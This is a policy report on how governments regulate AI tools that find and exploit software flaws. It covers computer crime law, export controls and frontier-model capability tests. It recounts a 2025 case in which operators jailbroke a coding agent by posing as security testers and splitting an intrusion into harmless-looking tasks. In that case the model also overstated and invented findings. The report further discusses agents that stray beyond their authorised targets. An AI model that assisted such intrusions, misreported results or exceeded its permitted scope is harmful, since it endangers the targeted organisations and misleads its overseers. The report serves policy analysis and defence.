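# How governments regulate AI that finds and exploits software flaws

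## What AI hacking tools do and which kinds of rule can reach them

AI hacking tools are programs in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, does some or all of the work of breaking into a computer network. Security firms sell them to organisations that want to find their own weak points before somebody else does. Spies and criminals also use them, sometimes the same products. The tools became a pressing security problem in late 2025, when models proved good enough to carry out most of an intrusion without a person directing each step. Much of the law that governments then turned to had been written earlier, with human hackers and ordinary software in mind.

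### The steps of an intrusion

An intruder usually begins with reconnaissance, gathering information about a target's people, networks and software before any break-in. Some of this information comes from public records. The intruder also sends small messages to the target's machines to learn which ones answer and what software they run.

The attacker next searches for a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is code or a set of steps that uses a vulnerability. The first exploit usually gives the intruder only limited rights on a minor machine, not access to anything worth stealing. The intruder then tries to gain more rights (privilege escalation) and move to other machines, often with passwords found along the way (lateral movement). The last step is theft or damage. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of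 tests for AI security agents, follows much the same sequence in its simulated networks.

Some vulnerabilities are zero-days: flaws that the software's maker does not know about, or that attackers are using before a fix exists. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) notes that an organisation may therefore have no ready-made fix to install. Many intruders do not need a zero-day, because plenty of organisations have not installed fixes released long ago.

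A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. The scaffold supplies the model with a goal and a list of tools. The model writes out the next action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. This loop may repeat thousands of times. Human testers have used most of these tools for years, and the model provides the judgement between steps. During reconnaissance, it sorts through many results and picks out the systems that matter. To find flaws, it reads code or a system's responses and identifies likely programming mistakes. It drafts an exploit and corrects it if the first attempt fails. Inside a network, it keeps track of which password opens which machine.

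An LLM-based scanner is software that uses a large language model to direct the search for exposed systems or software flaws. It may also write the exploit.

### One search, two uses

A technology is "dual use" when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends, and vulnerability search is an especially clear example. Somebody who tests a hospital's login page for errors does the same work whether or not the hospital hired them. New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, warns of AI-made exploits in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* and also suggests that defenders use AI to check their own code before putting it into service.

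The British government has tried this. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study, describes a trial that used frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the moment, to help defend the government. According to Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, the teams spent a month scanning code repositories at nine government organisations and launched no simulated attacks on networks. That restriction matters legally as well as technically, because an organisation that scans its own code doesn't access anyone else's machine. This kind of search can find many flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly helped to find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. A guest commentary for the London defence institute RUSI quotes that figure but notes that nobody had disclosed how severe the vulnerabilities were.

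Defenders and attackers differ in whether they have permission and in what they do with the flaws they find, but neither difference is visible in the software. Attackers can also act faster. They can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, which is slow anywhere with a lot of old equipment. Faster discovery therefore helps both sides, but it is far from clear that it helps them equally.

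### The example scanner

An invented product makes the legal questions easier to pin down. Suppose a US firm makes an agent that runs on a language model hosted by another company, and sells it to a European hospital group. This example scanner works in five stages:

1. It reads public records about the hospital group.
2. It probes the group's ports (the numbered entry points through which a machine accepts connections) and identifies software versions.
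3. It tests for flaws.
4. It writes a working exploit for a flaw that it has found.
5. It reports the results to the customer.

The scanner covers only the first part of an intrusion. It does not go on to move through the network or take patient records. Even so, the exploit from stage 4 may work just as well against any other hospital with the same software, and the report from stage 5 would give a thief a list of ways in. Besides the buyer and seller, the sale involves the company that hosts the model, which can see and refuse requests, and the maker of the flawed software. The maker has no contract with any of the others, but only it can repair the flaw for all its customers.

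### How it became a security question

This came to public attention through a case that Anthropic found in its own logs. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it to target roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

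Human operators chose the targets. The model then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, gathered passwords, moved between machines and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People stepped in at a few decision points, such as the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation and the final choice of what to take. In one sequence Anthropic described, one to four hours of work by the model needed two to ten minutes of a person's attention.

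Claude's training should have led it to refuse. To avoid a refusal, the operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests, and split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless on its own. The work they described closely resembled that of the example scanner. The sustained volume of activity eventually exposed them, and over ten days Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

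Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. The model often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The account comes from one company, which sees only the use of its own models and sells AI for defence. But a developer gains little by announcing that spies tricked its model into helping them break into computer systems, and the admission about invented findings makes the rest of the account easier to believe.

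In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public-facing arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published figures on simulated attacks by AI agents. It put the cost of one attempt at about £65, which is low enough that an attacker can afford many failures.

Two months later Google announced that it had, for the first time, caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker was a criminal group that planned to use the exploit widely. According to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), the flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems, and it let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check. A developer had written in an assumption about whom to trust that contradicted the tool's own login rules.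 Finding a mistake like that takes some understanding of what the programmer meant. Language models are better at this than older scanners, which search for known patterns.

Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw before the campaign could start, which Google said "may have prevented" it. The researchers inferred AI's role from the way the exploit script looked, so the evidence for it is indirect. They also found state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia using AI for vulnerability research, according to The Next Web's summary, *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*.

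The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies signed a joint warning, which the US National Security Agency published as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that the timeline "is not years, it is months". They added that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

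The statement recommends measures that its signatories admit are not new: exposing fewer systems, installing fixes faster, replacing unsupported equipment, controlling who can log in, and rehearsing for a breach. It also urges defenders to use AI themselves. It is addressed to business leaders and is not binding. CyberScoop, a trade publication, noted that the statement cites no classified evidence, and reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year despite the companies' efforts to restrict them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya expects the most advanced operations to stay with well-funded states, while criminals and hacktivists rely on commercial and open-source tools. The two forecasts are compatible, and a regulator has to plan for both well-funded states and people using widely available tools.

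### Where capability stands in late 2026

OpenAI grades its own models for dangerous abilities under a policy it calls the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber security. By 1 September it had made up its mind. A model is Critical, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, if it meets either of two conditions:

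- it can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many well-defended critical systems and without human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. In trials led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser into the computer underneath,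 and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

Two days later OpenAI publicly released the model as GPT-6 Astra and repeated the Critical rating in its *Safety overview* (2026). The released version has safeguards, and OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber functions for selected testers and defenders. When OpenAI tested whether the model could be tricked into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for Sol. This is a real improvement, but an attacker who can easily retry could still benefit from the 8.5 per cent that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI also has further layers of monitoring to back up the refusals. However, OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests, judged the safeguards sufficient and sold the model.

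On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, provided outside confirmation of the capability. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor beat Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range (a simulated network built for practice attacks). In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Both Astra models got through it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

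Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all twelve runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). That dollar estimate is lower than the NCSC's March figure, though the two may not include the same costs.

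The test had limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the simulated network, and, as Thesis9 points out, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A member of the public with an ordinary account would run into refusals, and a real company might notice the intruder. Even so, these models completed the attack without human help, and were not stopped by the invented findings that hampered the spies of 2025.

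Attacks outside the laboratory look more ordinary. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using scaffolds that security professionals had written for authorised test attacks, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, but the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed. A week later the agency called the latest models *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (2026). Regulators therefore have to deal with both frontier models that can find new flaws and cheaper models that exploit old flaws faster.

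### Four places where a rule can attach

A rule about hacking tools can apply to the act of breaking in, the software or model used, its developer or user, or the flaw itself. The example scanner falls under all four kinds of rule.

| The rule attaches to | Where the example scanner meets it | Cases that show it |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Probing and testing machines, stages 2 and 3 | Computer crime law; AI agents that broke into real systems during tests; government hacking by private companies |
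| The item | The sale abroad, and the exploit from stage 4 | Export controls on intrusion software; the 18-day restriction on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5; open-weight models |
| The developer or user | The model's host, the US firm and the hospital group | Project Glasswing; the US order of June 2026 on testing before release |
| The flaw | The report from stage 5 | The US government's handling of flaws it learns of; mandatory reporting in China and the European Union |

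Rules about the act of hacking don't need to define an AI tool. Unauthorised access is a crime in most countries whether a person or a program carries it out. But prosecution comes after the damage, and it does little to deter a state-sponsored group whose government will not hand it over.

Controls on the item itself can apply before anyone breaks in, but the item is hard to define. Anthropic found that the group that misused Claude relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, and that the group's own programming went mainly into connecting them. A definition broad enough to cover that combination would probably cover the example scanner too. Control also weakens once copies spread, which is why open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are so hard to control.

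The developer of a hosted model can vet customers, monitor requests and close accounts. Governments can require tests before release or let the company choose its customers. Either way, someone has to tell real security firms from fake ones. The 2025 operators passed as a real firm long enough to get into several networks.

A rule about the flaw avoids that question of identity. Once the maker has fixed a vulnerability and its customers have installed the fix, it matters much less who else knew about it or which model found it. The hard part is deciding who must be told first, because anyone told before the fix arrives, including a government, could exploit the flaw.

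## Scanning and probing under computer crime law

Legislators wrote computer crime law around unauthorized entry into a machine. Security policy discusses reconnaissance, the scanning and probing that comes before entry, less than any other stage, partly because so much of it is routine. In 2013 researchers at the University of Michigan released ZMap, a program that can check one port on every public address in IPv4, the internet's older addressing system, in under 45 minutes. Shodan and Censys, two commercial search engines for exposed machines, scan the internet continuously. As a result, strangers constantly probe computers such as a hospital's, and this rarely leads to a court case. Countries differ considerably on where, between a probe and a break-in, a crime begins.

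### Authorisation in American law

Congress passed the main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. 1030), in 1986. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or exceeds authorised access, and so obtains information from a "protected computer". That term covers practically any computer on the internet, including a foreign one whose use affects American commerce or communications, so a European hospital's server would probably qualify. A person "exceeds authorized access" by using permitted access to obtain or alter information that they have no right to obtain or alter.

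Separate offences cover damage, which means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. The most serious is sending code or commands with intent to cause damage. Someone who breaks in deliberately and causes damage recklessly or by accident commits a lesser offence. Attempts are also crimes. Victims can sue if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, or if the intrusion impaired, or could have impaired, someone's medical care.

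Congress never defined "authorization", and for years judges disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms or an employer's policy was a federal crime. The Supreme Court settled part of this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was permitted to use for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to access the database, whatever his motive. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, described a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, and the same applies to particular areas within it.

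In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether limits in contracts and policies count too. If only technical barriers count, a hospital's notice forbidding scans has no effect in criminal law when its server replies to anyone. The federal appeals court for the western states leaned toward that reading in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a case about a company that used software to copy public LinkedIn profiles. The judges thought that "without authorization" probably does not apply to pages anyone can open without a password, even after LinkedIn had told hiQ in writing to stop. The ruling was preliminary, however, and is binding only in that region.

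### Port scans in court

American courts have said very little about port scans. The usual citation is *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), from a federal trial court in Georgia. Scott Moulton, who maintained computers for a county's emergency call centre, scanned a network and reached a server that another contractor, VC3, looked after. VC3 complained about the time its staff had spent investigating, but the judge found no damage because the scan had impaired nothing.

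The ruling concerned a civil claim for damage and did not settle whether a port scan is unauthorised access, so it does not prove that port scanning is legal, though people sometimes cite it that way. Congress also changed the statute in 2001, so that a victim's reasonable costs of responding to an offence can now count towards the $5,000.

A later case comes closer to what an LLM-based scanner does. In 2010 two men used a script that guessed serial numbers, fed them to a public AT&T web server and collected about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners. A jury convicted one of them, Andrew Auernheimer, but an appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The judges also remarked in a footnote that no one had shown that the script got past a password or any other code-based barrier.

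On this reasoning, a port scan alone is probably not a federal crime, though the cases don't settle the question. The scan sends requests that the owner has set up the machine to answer, and it doesn't bypass any access control.

### The example scanner, stage by stage

The table applies these rules to the example scanner, along with the British ones that come later in the section.

| Stage | With the hospital group's consent | Without consent, US law | Without consent, UK law |
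|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads public records | Lawful | Lawful in nearly all cases | Lawful in nearly all cases |
| 2. Probes ports and versions | Lawful within the agreed range | Probably no offence, unless the operator means to cause damage | Possibly an offence already |
| 3. Tests for flaws | Lawful within the agreed range | An offence once a test gets past a barrier, or tries to | Very likely an offence |
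| 4. Writes an exploit | Lawful; running it needs agreement too | Writing it is no offence in itself; running it is | Writing it is an offence if the maker intends a criminal use |
| 5. Reports | Lawful | Depends on who receives the report and why | Supplying it is an offence if the supplier thinks criminal use likely |

Without the owner's consent, testing becomes illegal under American law somewhere within stage 3. Comparing a version number with a list of known flaws doesn't bypass any access control. Logging in with a factory-set password does, and a failed login counts as an attempt. Other tests are harder to classify. Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2014, caused web servers to send pieces of their memory to anyone who sent a malformed request. A common way to check for the flaw was to send the same request a thief would use and see what came back. A tester who looked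 at one harmless fragment and a thief who collected passwords for a week had both obtained information that the server's owner never meant to release.

Consent removes nearly all of this legal risk, so professional testers insist on a signed letter that lists addresses, dates and methods. But the hospital group can only give permission for machines it controls. Its booking system may run on a cloud company's servers, and the maker of an MRI machine may maintain it remotely over its own connection. An agent that follows such a connection moves from a lawful test to an unlawful one, and nothing on the network marks where the permission ends. Old medical equipment can also crash under an ordinary port scan. The crash would count as damage under the statute, but it would rarely be a crime unless it was intended or followed an unauthorised entry.

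### When the agent picks the next probe

A conventional scanner works through a list that a person has written. The example scanner chooses each probe based on the result of the last, so its operator may not know in advance which machines it will contact. American courts have dealt with a simpler program of this kind. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that guessed passwords, exploited known flaws and copied itself from machine to machine without further instructions. He had tried to limit its spread but miscalculated, and it disabled computers across the early internet. Morris argued that he had not intended the damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the statute at the time required intent only for the unauthorised access.

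So someone who tells an agent to get into whatever it can find cannot use the agent's choice of victim as a defence. The British act says explicitly that the intent need not relate to any particular computer.

The harder case is an operator who meant well. Suppose that the hospital group authorises a range of addresses and the agent, following a promising lead, breaks into a supplier's system outside it. The American offence requires intentional access without authorisation, and the operator intended no such thing. In Britain the accused must know that the access is unauthorised at the time when he causes the computer to act, and when this operator pressed "start" he believed that everything was in order. Recklessness would not fill the gap in the American act, where it matters only to damage that follows a deliberate intrusion. A firm that releases a badly supervised agent may therefore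 face civil claims and no criminal charge. (Developers whose own test agents broke into strangers' systems in 2026 have the same problem on a larger scale.)

In practice, the evidence would be in the scaffold, which holds the operator's instructions, any list of permitted addresses, and often the model's written reasons for each step. A prosecutor would want to know whether anyone had seen the agent leave its permitted range and let it continue.

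### Instructions to American prosecutors

The statute is so broad that its effect depends largely on which cases prosecutors bring. In May 2022 the Justice Department told its lawyers to decline prosecution for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Finding a flaw and then demanding money from the owner does not qualify.

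The policy appears to still be in force. *Policy Pulse* (2026), the weekly bulletin of the researchers' group disclose.io, counted it among existing protections in late July. However, it is only an internal instruction, so it gives a defendant no rights in court and does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. The same issue reports that a federal judge in Georgia ordered a security firm, Paradigm Shift Technology, to take down its published research on an iPhone exploit because a forensics company claimed that the work rested on its trade secrets. The policy did not help the firm because it covers prosecution for hacking, not trade secret claims.

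President Trump issued a second instruction on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. Section 4, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". It names the computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud statutes, and mentions AI agents that unlawfully obtain data for later crimes. The law firm Linklaters notes that the order creates no new offences. Because the instruction covers only people who act "illegally", port scans that were lawful before the order remained lawful after it.

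The order may still change behaviour. A prosecutor with a doubtful case, such as a student who used an agent to test a hospital without permission, now has one instruction to decline to prosecute if the student acted in good faith and another to give AI cases priority. Section 4 does not mention the 2022 policy or explain how to weigh the two instructions, and cautious researchers will notice the omission.

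Copyright law adds a further restriction. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to get around digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and one of these protects good-faith security research. The Justice Department modeled its definition of such research on the exemption's wording. The exemption has to be renewed in each round, and the Copyright Office opened the latest in June 2026. According to the early September issue of *Policy Pulse*, four petitions ask for renewal. They come from the computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, the trade association MEMA, Michael A. Specter, and the Software Freedom Conservancy. The bulletin reported no known opposition at the time and described renewal as likely. Comments were due by 28 September.

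The exemption covers devices that the researcher lawfully acquired or whose owner agrees to the test. It would let the example scanner's maker take apart a copy of the hospital's software in its own laboratory, but it doesn't cover someone probing a stranger's server. In 2024, the Copyright Office refused a separate exemption for research on AI systems, and the June issue of *Policy Pulse* notes that the current round is the first in which supporters can request it again.

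### Britain's earlier line

Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform "any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person is guilty even if they never gain access. Wilson (2019), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, describes this breadth as deliberate and compares the drafting with that of "inchoate" offences, such as attempt, which punish a step towards a harm.

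Rapid7 (2021), a company that sells vulnerability scanners, believes port scanning could meet this description. The doubt is about intent, since a person who only wants to count open ports may not be seeking access to anything behind them. The example scanner runs its second stage to prepare for the third, so without the owner's consent its operator would struggle to argue that he was only counting ports.

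Motive is no defence either. A commentary for RUSI criticises the central offence for not distinguishing criminals from defenders. Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, told Computer Weekly that police came to his door after wrongly connecting his research with the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack.

Under section 3A, which Parliament added in 2006, it is an offence to make, adapt or supply an "article", including a program or data, intending that somebody use it for computer misuse, or to supply one believing that such use is likely. The maximum sentence is two years. Under official guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a tool is on general commercial sale and has many legitimate users, so a firm that sells the example scanner to hospitals is unlikely to be prosecuted. Someone who posts a tuned exploit-writing agent on a criminal forum faces a much greater risk, even if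 the code is nearly identical.

### A defence for about 300 people

Researchers have campaigned since 2020 for a statutory defence, which would write into the Computer Misuse Act grounds on which a court must acquit. Ministers resisted for years. In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected amendments, saying they could give criminals a loophole, according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence that December.

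By early 2026 the debate was about how to reform the act. In February a Commons committee considered new clauses that would have required a review of it. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the question was "simply how" to reform the act, and the MPs who had proposed the clauses did not press them (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). In the Lords on 4 March, Lord Katz, speaking for the government, said it was developing a limited defence to section 1 for "trusted cyber security researchers" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). In May the King's Speech announced that the reform would be part of a forthcoming National Security Bill.

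Alexander Martin then obtained an account of the plan from people whom officials had briefed. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* lists its limits:

- the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems;
- the researcher would have to stop as soon as he identified a vulnerability, without confirming that it was real or how serious it was;
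- he would have to run the tests himself, and could not direct others to do so;
- he would have to be a British national with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council.

The claim that the defence would reach "300 of 69,600 researchers" is based on the last condition. *Policy Pulse* repeated the figure in June and July, and in June attributed it to an analysis presented at CyberUK, a government conference. The Record is more specific about the origin, reporting that officials told its reporter's sources that about 300 people hold the accreditation. The larger number is the whole British cyber security workforce, many of whom manage passwords or sell firewalls and never probe anyone's network. The fraction is therefore wrong as a share of researchers, whom nobody seems to have counted. But if only about 300 people hold the accreditation, no more than that could use the defence at present,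 and fewer if some are not British. More people could pay to seek accreditation, which critics call "pay to play".

The Home Office told The Record that the bill would balance legitimate research with national security. Officials reportedly want a narrow defence because they fear that a broad one would give malicious hackers legal cover, the same loophole Vallance had raised. Lord Fuller had called such a defence a hacker's charter in the Lords debate. The Record's sources suspected that the government mainly wanted to reduce its own legal exposure, since officials had admitted in meetings that the act constrained the police and the NCSC.

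It is reasonable to fear that criminals would use a defence for security researchers as legal cover. The spies who misused Claude in 2025 posed as security testers, and others would surely try the same in court. But a rule about conduct, such as a duty to stop at the first flaw and report it privately, already excludes most criminals, because they would have to go further to steal anything. It is much less clear what conditions on nationality and professional title would add. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, said such conditions would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The CyberUp Campaign's *Legitimate cyber security activities in the 21st Century* proposes instead that judges apply official guidance to what the defendant did, with help from independent experts. Industry groups also say that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have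 looser rules and no reported trouble convicting criminals. These groups have a stake in the outcome, but the government does not seem to have offered a counterexample.

The plan's oddest feature is that it protects scanning, which people have done with software for decades, but requires the researcher to do it in person. *Policy Pulse* reads this as a ban on automated tools. The Record reports only that the condition conflicts with the usual practice of supervising junior staff or automated tools, and that the proposals did not address AI agents. Sabeen Malik of Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that defenders need agents working "at machine speed" because attackers already have them. The example scanner's American maker could not use the defence anyway, and would not need it with the hospital's consent.

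Peers have tried another route through Amendment 164 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require the government to report within twelve months on whether researchers need a legal defence, with attention to what other countries do. A Lords committee sat on 1 and 3 September but did not reach the amendment. The bill was due for a major vote in late November, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026).

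### Germany's tool offence and Japan's state scans

German law is more lenient than British law towards scanning alone. Section 202a of the Criminal Code punishes gaining access to specially protected data by overcoming its protection, and an open port is not a form of protection. Section 202c, added in 2007, is a problem for toolmakers. It criminalises preparing such an offence by producing, obtaining, selling or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

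A program's "purpose" is hard to establish, and German security firms worried that the section outlawed tools they used every day. In 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the section covers only programs developed or altered with criminal use in mind, not those merely suitable for crime. The example scanner, which its maker built for hospitals, would therefore fall outside it. The test works less well for an agent built on a general language model, because nobody developed the model for hacking, and the criminal purpose may appear only in a few lines of instructions.

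A programmer's conviction in 2024 showed that good intentions do not reliably protect researchers from section 202a either. While investigating a fault for a client, he found a database password in readable form inside a company's software, used it, and saw that other customers' data was exposed. He reported the problem, and a court in Jülich fined him €3,000. In November that year the Justice Ministry published a draft under which access would not count as unauthorised if the person meant to find a flaw and report it to someone able to fix it, and if the access was necessary for that purpose. The draft would also have narrowed section 202c, which applies only to preparing an offence. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and in 2025 its successor promised legal certainty for researchers. The CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp Launches Report Showing UK Lagging Behind Peer Nations* lists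 Germany among countries that "have moved to refresh" their laws, a phrase that could include countries with only a draft.

Unlike the British plan, the German draft sets aside the person's nationality and qualifications and bases its test on what they did with the flaw. It would also let them confirm that the flaw exists, which makes the report far more useful to the company that receives it.

Japan has given new powers to the state rather than a legal defence to researchers. Its parliament passed an "active cyber defence" law in May 2025, which takes effect in stages by 2027. The government may collect and analyse technical data about communications that cross the country's borders, such as addresses, but not the content of messages. Police and, in the most serious cases, the armed forces may access and disable a server that attackers are using, even abroad. They normally need advance approval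 from an independent commission.

An older Japanese programme is closer to reconnaissance. In 2018 parliament amended the law governing NICT, a state research institute, to let it try common passwords on cameras, routers and similar devices across the country. A private researcher who logged in to a device this way would still be committing a crime. From February 2019 NICT surveyed about 200 million IP addresses, using around a hundred username and password combinations, and told internet providers which customers to warn.

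### Why no law counts the probes

None of these criminal statutes limits how many machines a person may probe, how fast, or with how much automation. Scale matters only through its consequences. Heavy traffic may slow a system and so count as damage, and a larger loss can bring a longer sentence. The nearest American authority on volume is a civil case, *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), in which a federal judge in California ordered a price-comparison site to stop making about 100,000 automated queries a day. The judge reasoned that similar querying by others would harm eBay's system.

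Recent AI rules do not fill the gap. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 applies to any illegal access with AI, however small. The order also tells agencies to set up a clearinghouse that "coordinates and deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities", but participation is voluntary and outsiders need no permission to scan. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (disclose.io, 2026) found that ten state bills on frontier models regulate developers and contain no safe harbour for researchers who use AI. One of them, in Michigan, would require large developers to plan for a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model", but does not mention how many systems the attacker scans. Japan's password survey had a legal scope, but it only defined what one institute was permitted to do and did not limit anyone else.

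A numerical limit would be easy to write but would probably catch the wrong people. Universities and companies such as Censys scan openly from addresses that anyone can look up, while a criminal can spread the same probes over thousands of hijacked machines and stay below any threshold. AI has changed the analysis of results rather than the volume of scanning, since ZMap could already cover the internet in 2013. Skilled people used to have to read the results and work out which of a million answers deserved a second look. The example scanner does this after the reply has arrived, on its maker's own computers, where no law on unauthorised access applies.

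## Export controls on intrusion software, from 2013 to today

A government that licenses exports of hacking tools can ask who the buyer is and refuse the sale without proving anyone's intent in court. But its officials first have to describe the controlled goods on a list. They can describe a machine tool by its accuracy and a missile by its range, but intrusion software has no such measurements. Governments agreed on a description in 2013 and took four years to correct it.

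### A shared list without legal force

The description comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. It replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee that kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, COCOM's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and reached agreement in December 1995. The Arrangement's members include Russia, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and nearly every EU country. China and Israel are not members, although Israel bases its own dual-use controls on the Wassenaar list.

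The list has no legal force until a government adopts it. Members agree on changes by consensus each December and then write them into their own rules, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) explained when it began doing so for the United States. The bureau, known as BIS, is the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of dual-use goods.

The Wassenaar Arrangement makes decisions by consensus, so any member can veto a change. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that a Russian veto has blocked several additions, and that a growing number of states and the EU have responded by adopting controls outside the Arrangement. Members still agree on smaller changes. They published an updated list on 5 December 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025). But a new entry for AI hacking agents would need Russia's agreement.

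### What counts as intrusion software

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added intrusion software to its export control list in December 2013. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* traces the idea to non-governmental organisations that feared repressive governments were using such software to spy on dissidents and reporters.

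The definition has two parts, and a program must meet both. This is how it stood in August 2026 in the regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security:

- **Evasion.** Someone must have specially designed or modified the program to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". These are techniques that make a computer run code safely, such as sandboxing (confining a program to a closed area) or shuffling the layout of memory so that an attacker cannot predict it.
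- **Effect.** The program must also extract data, alter system or user data, or divert another program from its normal path so that it carries out instructions from outside.

The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software, and hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine.

These entries require a licence for equipment and programs built or adapted to create intrusion software, control it or deliver it to a target, and for the technology (technical know-how) to develop it. Intrusion software itself does not need a licence. The digital rights group Access Now illustrated the difference with products from two European spyware makers, FinFisher and Hacking Team. The program that hides on a dissident's phone is intrusion software and so is not controlled, but the software a police officer uses to run it is.

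Under these controls, a traveller who carries an infected phone across a border is not exporting controlled goods, and an antivirus company can send a spyware sample to a colleague abroad. Exploits built for military use, however, may fall under American arms export rules.

### The American draft of 2015

In May 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed adopting the Wassenaar entry on intrusion software. Its draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), used Wassenaar's original wording, which covered tools for the "operation" of intrusion software and for "communication with" it. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and BIS would normally have refused one for tools that had or supported zero-day exploits.

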